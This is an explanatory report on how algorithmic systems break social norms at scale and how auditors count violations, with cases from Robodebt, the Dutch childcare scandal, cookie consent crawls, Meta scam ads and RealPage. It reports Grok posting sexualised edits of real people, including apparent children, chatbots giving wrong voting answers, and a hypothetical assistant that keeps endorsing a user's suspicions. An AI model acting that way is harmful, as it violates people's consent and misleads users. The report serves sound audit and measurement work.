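# Widespread violations of social norms by algorithms, and how to detect and measure them

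## How algorithms can break social norms on a large scale without anyone counting

Software now ranks the posts that people read, sets some of the prices they pay, sorts their job applications and answers their questions. An *algorithmic system* is software of this kind together with its data and the procedures around it. A bank's credit-scoring system, for example, includes the scoring model, the loan records it is based on and the rule that sends borderline cases to a clerk. The *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system, in this case the bank.

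A *social norm* is a standard of conduct that a society broadly shares, whether or not it is written into law. For example, most people agree that a lender should not refuse a customer for being black, and most would object to a chatbot that deceives a child. A *violation* is an output, a decision or a pattern of outputs that breaks a stated norm. Often the violation is visible only in the pattern. A bank that refuses black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same finances has broken the norm, even if every refusal letter looks reasonable. A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which society restricts unequal treatment.

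To find out whether a system breaks a norm, researchers run an *algorithm audit*, a planned test of its behaviour against a stated standard. The idea comes from the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development tested landlords for racial discrimination. Researchers later sent employers equivalent résumés under names that suggested different races. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar tests for internet platforms.

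The *prevalence* of a violation is the share of a stated total that involves it, and the *denominator* is that total. If 3 of every 100 ads that users see are fraudulent, the prevalence is 3% and the denominator is ads seen. Published figures often lack one or the other. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025, in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Converting that count to a prevalence requires the total number of ads Meta showed. Meta's staff also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The denominator here is revenue in dollars rather than ads shown, and a Meta spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

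### Small rates and large numbers

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 10 million decisions, each about a different person, and gets 1 in every 1,000 wrong. The errors harm 10,000 people, yet the agency can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy. Each person harmed sees only their own decision, and an adviser who handles 200 of these cases a year has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of seeing no errors that year.

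The overall rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. If all 10,000 errors affect a group of 100,000 claimants, perhaps those with a particular disability, then one in ten members of that group gets a wrong decision while the overall rate stays at one in a thousand. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup. They also warn that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings, so dividing the data into ever smaller groups doesn't solve the problem.

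### Whose goals the system serves

A system can do this sort of damage whether it follows its operator's wishes or works against them. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effects on others, from *social alignment*, in which its goals fit those of society as a whole, taking into account the interests of everyone it affects.

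Their example of a failure of direct alignment is a résumé screener. Ted, who builds it, wants to avoid racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the data still contain names, addresses and schools, which all correlate with race, and the system uses them to reproduce the bias of past hiring, contrary to Ted's intention.

Mark's case is different because his model achieves the goal he set. He builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and does not change course. This is a failure of social alignment because the polarisation is an externality, an effect on people who never agreed to it and whom nobody compensates.

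Korinek and Balwit also give a second version of Mark, who is dismayed when he learns about the polarisation. They class his feed as a failure of direct alignment, since he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The model and the harm are the same in both versions, so an outsider cannot tell from a system's outputs which kind of failure produced them, but can count the harm without knowing. Ted and the dismayed Mark would presumably act on that count, while the other Mark presumably would not, since he already knows about the polarisation. LaCroix (2026) takes this further in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

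### Harm without ill intent

Nobody in Ted's story means any harm, and the same is often true of real cases. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth trace such harm to the ordinary method of machine learning. A designer specifies an objective, usually some stand-in for accuracy or profit, and a program searches for the model that scores highest on it. The search doesn't account for anything the designer left out of the objective. If a model can make slightly more profit by treating one group worse, nothing in the procedure prevents it.

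The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It used each patient's predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, though the manufacturer later found the same bias in its own national data.

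In the health case the objective was a poor substitute for what the designers cared about, but a sensible objective can also lead to a skewed result because of what other people are doing. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and told the platform to show it to both men and women. Men received about 2.5 million showings and women about 2.0 million. Among people aged 35 to 44, the gap was 45%. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, against 0.131%), so the platform was not responding to a lack of interest among women. The researchers also found no link between the gap and how unequal the sexes were in each country. The explanation that fitted was that other advertisers, including retailers, pay more to reach women, so a system that looks for the cheapest delivery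 will show the ad to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that a regulator who read the code would probably have seen only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down.

### Why the harm is poorly measured

People whom a system treats badly usually can't compare their treatment with anyone else's. A woman who never saw a careers ad does not know that a man with the same interests did, and she has no refusal letter to complain about. Individual reports can still reveal a harm, but under the scheme that *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes, somebody has to pool the reports before anyone can act on them.

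The operator holds the records needed for a comparison. When Obermeyer's team took its finding to the algorithm's manufacturer, the company confirmed it on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer had the means to check, but did so after outsiders raised the question. Paying customers also see little of the data. Lambrecht and Tucker received totals for their own campaign by country, age and sex, but not rival advertisers' bids or the platform's method of scoring ads.

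Korinek and Balwit note that operators are sometimes unaware of a harm and lack sufficient incentive to find out. Finding out can also be expensive. Horwitz reported that in the first half of 2025 Meta barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from any action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, though Meta says this was not a hard limit. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents according to which the company rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. US states also accused Meta at trial of hiding research it did have, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). The trial ended in August 2026 with a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*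 (2026). Operators do sometimes count violations. Meta estimated its scam ads, but the public learned the number from a reporter.

The norm may be vague or in dispute. Kearns and Roth observe that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict mathematically. For example, a bank that lends to every group at the same rate will generally not refuse creditworthy people in every group at the same rate. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) identifies no established threshold for something like the variety of news a person sees. Even a count of scams depends on whose definition is used. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff judged that only 23%, or about 34, broke the platform's rules, while the others broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter. Korinek and Balwit propose holding systems only to the choices on which a society broadly agrees, but someone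 must still decide which norms qualify.

Many systems adapt to each user and keep changing. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that such a chatbot can behave in many different ways, whereas auditors typically test a version with no memory of any user. Two people from the same demographic group may also disagree about whether a reply was offensive. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that endorses one user's suspicions of other people, session after session, in replies that would each pass review. Checking single replies could not detect this pattern. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) adds that formal audits miss problems partly because norms change and partly because the developers who run the audits have cultural blind spots.

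Finally, the operator is rarely the only cause. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders put pictures of their own cleavage on videos and labelled the videos as responses to popular topical clips, apparently so that YouTube would recommend them next. Sandvig and colleagues use this example to show how a site could pair political news with breasts without any designer intending it or anyone breaking a law. In the case of the careers ad, the other contributors were unconnected shops that were bidding for women's attention.

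Proving that a loan officer is biased is difficult. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* that algorithms can be examined more closely than human decision-makers, provided that the law gives investigators the right access. Kearns and Roth explain in their Brookings article that an auditor needs only a few averages and no code to compare how often a system wrongly flags members of two groups. When they wrote, academics and journalists were doing most such audits, one at a time and often in breach of the companies' terms of service, so they proposed that regulators audit algorithms continuously.

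### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about a harmful system often fail to separate whether a violation occurs, how common it is, and whether the algorithm caused it. Each question needs different evidence. One well-documented case can establish that a violation occurs. Estimating how common it is requires a denominator and a fair sample. Showing that the algorithm caused it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under some other arrangement.

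The careers ad shows how much more we can know about one violation than about how common such violations are. If the norm is that men and women should have an equal chance to see a job ad, the delivery of this ad violated it. Lambrecht and Tucker saw a skew in the same direction on three other advertising platforms, but they tested only one ad, so how common such skews are among job ads in general remains unknown. They got further than most in identifying the cause, because they ruled out the rival explanations and concluded that a delivery system and a market had produced the skew together.

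With Meta's scam ads, by contrast, the violation is beyond doubt and the count is enormous, at 15 billion a day. But criminals wrote the ads, and the count does not separate what they would have achieved anyway from what Meta's delivery system added. The system probably added something, because Meta selects ads by interest, and Horwitz reported that a user who clicks on one scam ad therefore tends to be shown others.

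It is hard to separate the algorithm's influence on a feed like Mark's from the user's own choices, because a person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. To do this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left users feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers also asked users about their preferences, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, which suggests that the ranking was not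 just giving them the angrier posts they wanted. This is good evidence that the ranking itself raised the hostility users saw. Two weeks of tweets cannot show how much it added to polarisation in the country, which was the harm in Mark's story.

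## What has been documented so far, and how firm the figures are

The figure of 15 billion scam ads a day at Meta leaked from the company, and outsiders cannot check it. The finding that the careers ad reached too few women is easier to check, because it came from an experiment that anyone with an advertising budget could repeat. Much of what the public knows about violations is a similar mix of evidence that outsiders can and cannot check, and the most quoted figures are not always the firmest.

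The evidence comes in roughly five kinds. An *official inquiry* can compel witnesses and documents, so it usually settles whether a violation happened. A *full count* covers every case in a set of records. A *random sample* examines some cases and scales up the result, with a calculable sampling error. An *internal estimate* comes from the operator's own staff, who have the data but whose methods outsiders rarely see. An *allegation* is a claim, however detailed, that no court or independent body has tested. One case can draw on several kinds of evidence, since one may show that a violation occurred and another how many people it affected.

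### Due process: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, violated most people's expectation that a government will look at a person's own case before accusing them of owing money. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly amount with what the person had reported while on benefits.

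Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she claimed benefits. People in this position had to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't, the department declared a debt, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

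The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Beach in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,100 per person and collected roughly A$2,000 from each person who paid. These figures are about as firm as any in this field, because the government knew whom it had billed and admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging alone. A Royal Commission had already found the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

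But these figures count unlawful debts, not all of which were false. Some of the 433,000 people had presumably been overpaid, and income averaging could not show which. The figures also don't measure suffering. Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. It provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that group members received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Beach also noted that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme was running, but the department went on billing other people.

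The Dutch figures are less firm. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and demanded back all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, but that count does not show how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been accused.

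The main source for the number of victims is the compensation scheme. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, with an average award of about €40,400, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report to parliament. The whole recovery operation has a budget of €11.3 billion. It had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including a little over €1.7 billion in basic compensation to parents, according to the ministry's written answers in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

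In June 2026 the newspaper NRC alleged that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials recognised many parents as victims on the ground that the tax office had stopped their benefit without first writing to them. The tax office's records showed that it had written to many of these parents. Government auditors found the records accurate, but the recovery operation did not use them.

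In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), Sandra Palmen, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that a record of a standard letter shows that it was sent, but not whether or how the parent answered. She also said that only a new assessment of every parent could settle the number, and that she would not order one. If NRC is right, the true figure could be below 24,000. It could also be higher than the official figure, because the count omits any wronged parent who never applied.

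It is even less clear how many of these people an algorithm harmed. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the false accusations to the tax office's fraud-detection algorithm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk-scoring model that used nationality as an input, but the tax office introduced it only in 2013, nine years into the period. The parliamentary committee that reported in 2020 blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*.

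Palmen's letter lists five criteria for one of the main grounds for compensation, including stopping a benefit without an individual assessment and cutting it over the slightest irregularity. All five describe how officials treated a parent, and none requires that software had picked the parent out. The 43,753 are therefore people whom the government considers wronged by the procedure as a whole, and the total does not show how many of them the model picked out.

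Rulings on individual complaints provide some direct evidence of discrimination. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints from parents and found unlawful racial distinctions in 28, nearly all of them indirect. Because these parents chose to complain, that proportion can't be applied to other parents.

### Privacy: websites that ignore a refusal

In the European Union, a website generally needs a visitor's consent before it sets tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a browser from one page to the next. Researchers can easily test whether sites obey a refusal, because a program can click the refusal button and check whether the site sets tracking cookies anyway.

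Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, tested about 97,000 sites popular in Europe. Their crawler looked for a cookie notice, used a language model to identify the "reject" button, clicked it, and browsed a few more pages. A second model then classified the cookies in the browser to find any used for advertising or analytics. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 10,615 (65.4%) still set such cookies after rejection.

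The researchers also checked 500 sites by hand. The crawler had flagged 54 of them for ignoring a refusal, and 49 of those flags were correct. It had missed another 29 sites that ignored a refusal. If the same proportion of all its flags is correct, about 59% of the sites with a reject button ignored refusals, not counting any the crawler missed. These errors are tolerable for estimating how common the practice is, but Bouhoula and colleagues warn that a regulator could not fine anybody based on the crawler's results alone.

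The choice of what to count makes a much bigger difference. An earlier study found ignored refusals on only 5% of sites that used an industry standard for recording consent, while Bouhoula and colleagues found them on 81.9% of sites that used the same standard. The earlier study checked the choice each site recorded. Bouhoula and colleagues checked the cookies each site set, which also counts sites that record a refusal correctly but keep tracking.

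Both percentages are shares of sites, not visits. The share of visits affected may be higher, because the most popular sites were more likely to ignore a refusal. Among sites in the top thousand for their country, 70.1% did so, compared with 57.2% in the least popular group tested. The figures also exclude sites that offer no way to refuse. More than half of the notices with an accept button had no reject button.

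*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025), a successor study, reports higher figures. In October 2024, Tang and colleagues visited popular English-language sites through servers in eight places. When visited from Ireland, 86% of sites ignored at least one refusal, compared with 81% from Australia. These higher figures are not evidence of a rise, because the study covered only sites with consent tools from a few vendors and pooled ten crawls, which gave ten chances to detect a violation on each site.

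*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that 62% of 602 sites sent more requests to trackers after a visitor refused cookies than before the visitor had made a choice. Refusing still seems to prevent most of the tracking that accepting would have added, since sites made an average of about 44 tracker requests per visit after a refusal and about 219 after an acceptance.

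Visible compliance has since improved. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries. They found that the compliance rate for offering a "reject all" button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, and rose more where regulators were more active. But counting buttons does not test whether they work, and Bouhoula and colleagues found that popular sites were more likely to have the button and also more likely to ignore clicks on it.

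### Consent and dignity: the images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot Grok would edit photographs on request to undress people or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and then post the results publicly. Anyone on the site could see this happening. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to estimate how often it happened.

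One study took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over eleven days, and used software to classify the sample. About 65% of the sampled images were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to the full set, that is about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

With a sample of this size, sampling error on the first estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. The error is proportionally larger for images of children, where the estimate depends on few cases and ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition used affects the figures more than sampling error does. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and estimated 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images for nine of those days.

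Neither number shows how many people Grok depicted without their consent. The Center had no access to the original photographs or the users' requests, so its total includes any images people made of themselves and any made from photographs that were already sexualised. The total excludes images made in the separate Grok app and never posted on X. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

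### Honest dealing and fair pricing

The Meta documents that Horwitz reported on contain two figures for revenue from fraudulent ads. The first, a projected 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, also includes ads for banned goods. The second covers only ads with clear signs of fraud and is less than half as large, at about $7 billion a year. According to the same reporting, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers more for ads when the certainty was lower.

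Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that a later review had found many legitimate ads within the 10.1%, but it did not give a corrected percentage. It also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months, which could mean that there were fewer scams or that fewer people bothered to report them. Staff wrote the estimates for managers deciding how much to spend on enforcement, so they had little reason to exaggerate for the public. The documents are therefore good evidence that the problem was enormous, though they don't reliably establish any exact figure.

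In the RealPage case, even the violation is disputed. Landlords gave RealPage, a rental software company, data on their actual rents and vacancies, and its software recommended a price for each flat. The US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords were in effect setting rents together instead of competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing and pointed out that landlords could reject a recommendation.

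RealPage settled in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least a year old. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has found that renters paid too much.

The best-known estimate of the cost to tenants comes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated that the software cost tenants in affected flats an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion across the country in 2023. Nobody can observe what the same flats would have rented for without the software, so the estimate relies on an economic model of how independent landlords would have behaved. This is a reasonable way to get an order of magnitude, but the result is much less firm than the Robodebt figures, which are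 based on a list of debts.

### Accurate information: chatbots and voting

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

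Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is fair in principle, since voters use the ordinary product, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

This error rate is based on the tester's questions. Voters would encounter a lower rate if they mostly ask easier questions, and possibly a higher one if they ask about obscure local rules. The figure also doesn't measure how many people acted on a wrong answer.

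### How the cases compare

| Case | Evidence that it happened | Evidence for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Official inquiry and court judgment | Full count of unlawful debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Official inquiries | Full count of people compensated; number of real victims disputed |
| Ignored cookie refusals | Repeated outside tests | Share of popular sites, with known error rates |
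| Grok images | Public posts | Random sample, sorted by software |
| Meta scam ads | Internal documents | Internal estimate, which Meta disputes |
| RealPage | Allegation, settled without admission | Economic model |
| Voting answers | Outside test | Share of the tester's own questions |

An official inquiry does not guarantee a reliable figure. The Dutch scandal has had two parliamentary inquiries, yet its number of victims is less certain than the number of sexualised images that a campaign group estimated in a few weeks. This is mostly because images are easier to count. A second person can check an image in the sample, but whether a parent suffered an injustice in 2012 depends on letters, memories and a political decision about whom to believe.

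Outside tests, such as the cookie crawls, don't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of evidence. Anyone can repeat them, unlike Meta's estimate, which only Meta can repeat. But the tester chooses which sites or questions to test, and the rate found for one set may not hold for another.

### Worse than what?

None of these numbers is enough by itself to show that an algorithm made matters worse. People often did the job before the software, and they break norms too. If clerks wrongly refuse 5 claims in every 1,000 and the program that replaces them wrongly refuses 1, the program still harms people but is an improvement on the clerks.

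The clerk's violations can also be harder to find than an algorithm's, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue. A manager who turns down a job applicant can give a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different name on the form. An investigator with access to a model can do so thousands of times. The record may therefore contain fewer human violations partly because they leave less evidence.

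Direct comparisons are rare. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports one from New York City, where judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. The researchers trained a model to predict who would miss a court date if released. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on differences in how many people each judge releases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model choose some of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

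In a simulation across the city, using the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. It could also have reduced racial disparities. Real judges might ignore such a model or use it selectively, but the result is still evidence that the human baseline can be poor.

The Dutch recovery operation shows that human decisions can also be unreliable and late. Its quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. (If NRC is right, some of those reversals were themselves mistakes.) The agency was set up to repair a failure of due process, and it gave each parent in the full assessment a personal case handler. Judges set it a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines,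 or nearly four in five.

Comparing error rates is not enough, however, because software also changes how many decisions are made. Suppose officials review 20,000 cases a year and wrongly accuse 10% of the people, or 2,000. An automated system that wrongly accuses only 2%, but is cheap enough to review a million cases a year, would wrongly accuse 20,000.

Sometimes the algorithm had no human predecessor. Nobody followed newspaper readers from one paper to the next before cookies, so the natural comparison for cookies is with no tracking. For RealPage, it is with landlords who set rents independently. For a chatbot, it is with whatever the voter would otherwise have consulted, perhaps the election office's website or a misinformed neighbour.

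### Where little has been counted

Researchers have tended to study systems they can reach from a browser. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits, of which 25 examined search engines and 12 examined advertising. By type of harm, 29 concerned distortion, such as skewed search results, 21 concerned discrimination, and only 12 concerned anything else. Bandy found few audits of Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn, and few that considered people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Some of these gaps have since narrowed, for example through Milli's work on Twitter.

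The research also leans toward English. Bandy's review included only articles in English, and Tang and colleagues tested only English-language sites. Bouhoula and colleagues covered eleven languages but had to drop Greek because their translation software turned "Accept all cookies" into "Cookie policy". Greek is an official language of the European Union and is backed by a well-funded privacy law, so researchers can expect worse problems with less widely supported languages. The two best-documented benefits scandals come from rich countries where parliaments, courts and newspapers could force the release of records. A similar scheme elsewhere could easily leave no public total.

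Work is perhaps the most important gap in the research. Job advertisements have been studied, but there is much less research on platforms such as Upwork and Taskrabbit, where a ranking determines which freelancers a client sees. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who gradually stop receiving invitations. The cause might be a demotion by the algorithm, falling demand, a change in the freelancer's profile or clients' preferences, and the freelancer can't tell which. Someone who is refused a benefit receives a dated letter, whereas any harm to a freelancer is spread across hundreds of searches that the freelancer never sees.

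In the largest recent survey, published in 2026, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority questioned 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries. They classified 43% as facing "comprehensive control", a combination of surveillance, competitive incentives and little freedom over their work. As Wang points out, this was a convenience sample, made up of workers who were easy to reach, so the percentage cannot be generalized to all platform workers. The survey also did not measure how a drop in ranking affects income. Measuring this would require dated records of each worker's rank and eligibility, along with the jobs on offer at the time, and the platforms hold those records.

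## Turning a norm into something that can be counted

The two studies that put ignored cookie refusals at 5% and 81.9% both started from the norm that a site should respect a refusal, but they counted different things as violations.

### From a norm to a count

Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the steps between a norm and a count. The auditor first states the norm precisely enough for somebody to disagree with it. "The agency should check a person's actual earnings before telling them that they owe money" is specific enough to test, whereas "The agency should treat claimants fairly" is too vague.

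The next step is to specify who owes what to whom. In this case, the agency owes each person who gets a debt notice a fortnight-by-fortnight check of their earnings. It also owes taxpayers a reasonable effort to recover overpayments, but that is a separate norm that needs its own count.

The auditor then chooses an observable event, ideally one that two people reading the same file would record in the same way. The event could be a notice sent when the file held neither a payslip nor an employer's statement for the right period. An official's failure to "consider" a case would not work, because nobody can observe it.

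The denominator depends on the question. Suppose the agency sends notices to 100,000 of its million claimants in a year, and 40,000 of those notices are unchecked. Dividing by notices shows that 40% of the agency's accusations are unchecked, while dividing by claimants gives a claimant's risk of receiving an unchecked accusation that year, which is 4%. Complaints would be a poor denominator because they leave out everyone who paid without complaining.

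Next, the auditor sets a threshold. A single unchecked notice breaks the norm, so in that case the threshold only determines what rate should trigger action. For norms about equal treatment, the threshold is part of the definition, because somebody has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large. US regulators do this for hiring with the four-fifths rule. It is best to fix the number before seeing the results, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

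Finally, the auditor tries the definition on hard cases. Some people whom the agency never checked did owe the money. Their notices still count as violations because the norm concerns the check, but they would not count under a norm against false accusations. In another case, the file contains a payslip that no official opened. The definition does not count this notice as a violation, although it plainly breaks the norm, so the auditor should rewrite the definition to require that the debt calculation used the payslip. Meta's scam rules did badly on this kind of test, covering only 23% of the scams that Singapore's police had sent the company.

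### Whether the count captures the norm

Medical need, risk and fairness are *constructs*, ideas that nobody can observe directly. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of a construct, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the social sciences' tests of validity to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*.

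They begin with reliability, which is whether repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. Human Rights Watch reported that Britain's Universal Credit benefit failed this test. The system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit. The developers might have noticed the problem if they had rerun the calculation with different starting dates.

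A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable, so validity needs tests of its own. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven:

| Test | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scores 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests stand in for crimes, which misses unsolved crimes and includes false arrests |
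| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | A measure of social status matches gender perfectly |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients with equal predicted costs are not equally ill |
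| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? | Students from rich families count as low-status because their incomes are low |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools teach to the test |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, not as pass or fail. They also warn that agreement between measures can be falsely reassuring. For example, two crime-risk scores that both rely on arrests will tend to agree, but they will also share the same fault.

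### A wrong proxy: cost in place of illness

An algorithm chose patients for a programme of extra care by predicting their medical costs. The predictions were a valid measure of cost, but they were badly biased when used to measure how much care patients needed.

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer's team obtained the algorithm's scores, costs, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score.

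Measured by cost, the algorithm showed almost no bias. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost an average of $35,541, and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 that white patients had. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

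The often-quoted rise in the Black share of selected patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients were Black. The share rose to 21.0% when the target was avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's top group still accounted for 18.2% of all avoidable costs, nearly as much as the total-cost model's 18.7%. Doctors' judgement corrected only a small part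 of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

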